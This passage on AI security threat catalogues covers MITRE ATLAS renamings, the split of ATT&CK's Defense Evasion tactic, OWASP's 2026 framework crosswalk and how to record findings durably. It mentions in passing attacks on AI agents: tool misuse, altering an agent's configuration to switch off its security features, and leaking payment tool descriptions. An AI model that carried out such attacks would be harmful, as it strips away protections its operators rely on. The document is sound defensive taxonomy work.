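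ATLAS avoids most of this because a technique's number does not depend on its importance, but the names do change. In September 2025, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The change also broadened the technique, since an attacker can misuse a tool without compromising it. People who search old reports by the new name will miss earlier cases, so searching by number is more reliable.

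ATLAS also depends on ATT&CK, from which it takes 14 of its 16 tactics. On 28 April 2026, MITRE split one of these, Defense Evasion, into Stealth (for attackers who hide) and Defense Impairment (for attackers who disable security measures). A month later, CyberDefenders still showed Defense Evasion in the ATLAS matrix.

The split can mislead anyone who converts old findings by tactic number. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* shows that Stealth kept TA0005, the number that used to belong to Defense Evasion. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE listed Modify AI Agent Configuration under Defense Evasion because an attacker could use it to turn off the agent's security features. A program that followed the old number would now file this technique under Stealth, although it fits Defense Impairment. MITRE published a crosswalk in two machine-readable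 formats to help users move to the new version, which is useful for anyone with many old findings.

### OWASP's appendix of 2026

OWASP has tried to make its own crosswalks more dependable. In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to other frameworks. The 2026 edition replaces them with one appendix that maps all ten entries to nine frameworks, and states which version of each framework it used. Invicti lists the nine:

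| Publisher | Frameworks in the appendix |
|---|---|
| MITRE | ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework, and AI 600-1, its companion document on generative AI |
| OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications, GenAI Data Security and AIVSS |
| Cloud Security Alliance | AI Controls Matrix |

Stating the version, which software developers call pinning, lets readers check a mapping against the text OWASP used. This is particularly useful for AIVSS because scores from different versions are not comparable. Pinning also lets OWASP correct the mappings in one place instead of ten.

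Pinning stops the references from drifting, as Invicti says, but it doesn't keep the mappings current. MITRE released another version of ATT&CK in October 2026, two months after OWASP's list came out, so the appendix's ATT&CK mappings are already out of date. A company that uses the latest ATT&CK has to check whether the technique it wants has a new number. OWASP could help by updating the appendix separately from the list, since a change at MITRE is no reason to vote again on the ten threats.

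The appendix also leaves out NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues. The two NIST documents it lists are about managing risk, so an auditor who has to report by the taxonomy's classes must match the entries to them by hand.

Companies can prevent most of these problems in their own records. A tester should write "LLM08:2026" instead of "LLM08" and add a sentence about what happened, such as "the assistant showed a customer the descriptions of its payment tools". The company can then refile the case under any later edition. OWASP could solve the numbering problem for everyone by giving each threat a permanent number and printing the rank beside it.

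### Catalogues that fall out of use

When a catalogue is no longer updated, its maintainers can direct readers to a successor. MITRE did this with its first catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of October 2020. It relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in 2021 and added the ATLAS release note to the old project's files.

It is less clear whether anyone still maintains OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10, which covers attacks on models in general, including classifiers such as spam filters and fraud detectors. OWASP issued it in 2023 as draft version 0.3. The 2026 appendix includes three other OWASP publications but not this one. That is only weak evidence that OWASP has abandoned it, because the appendix is about language-model applications.

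A bank with a fraud detector can still use the draft as a reminder of what to test, but should not treat its order as a current ranking. The bank can find up-to-date descriptions in NIST's chapter on predictive AI and the older parts of ATLAS, which cover evasion, poisoning and the copying of models in more detail. Neither ranks the attacks, so the bank will have to set its own priorities.
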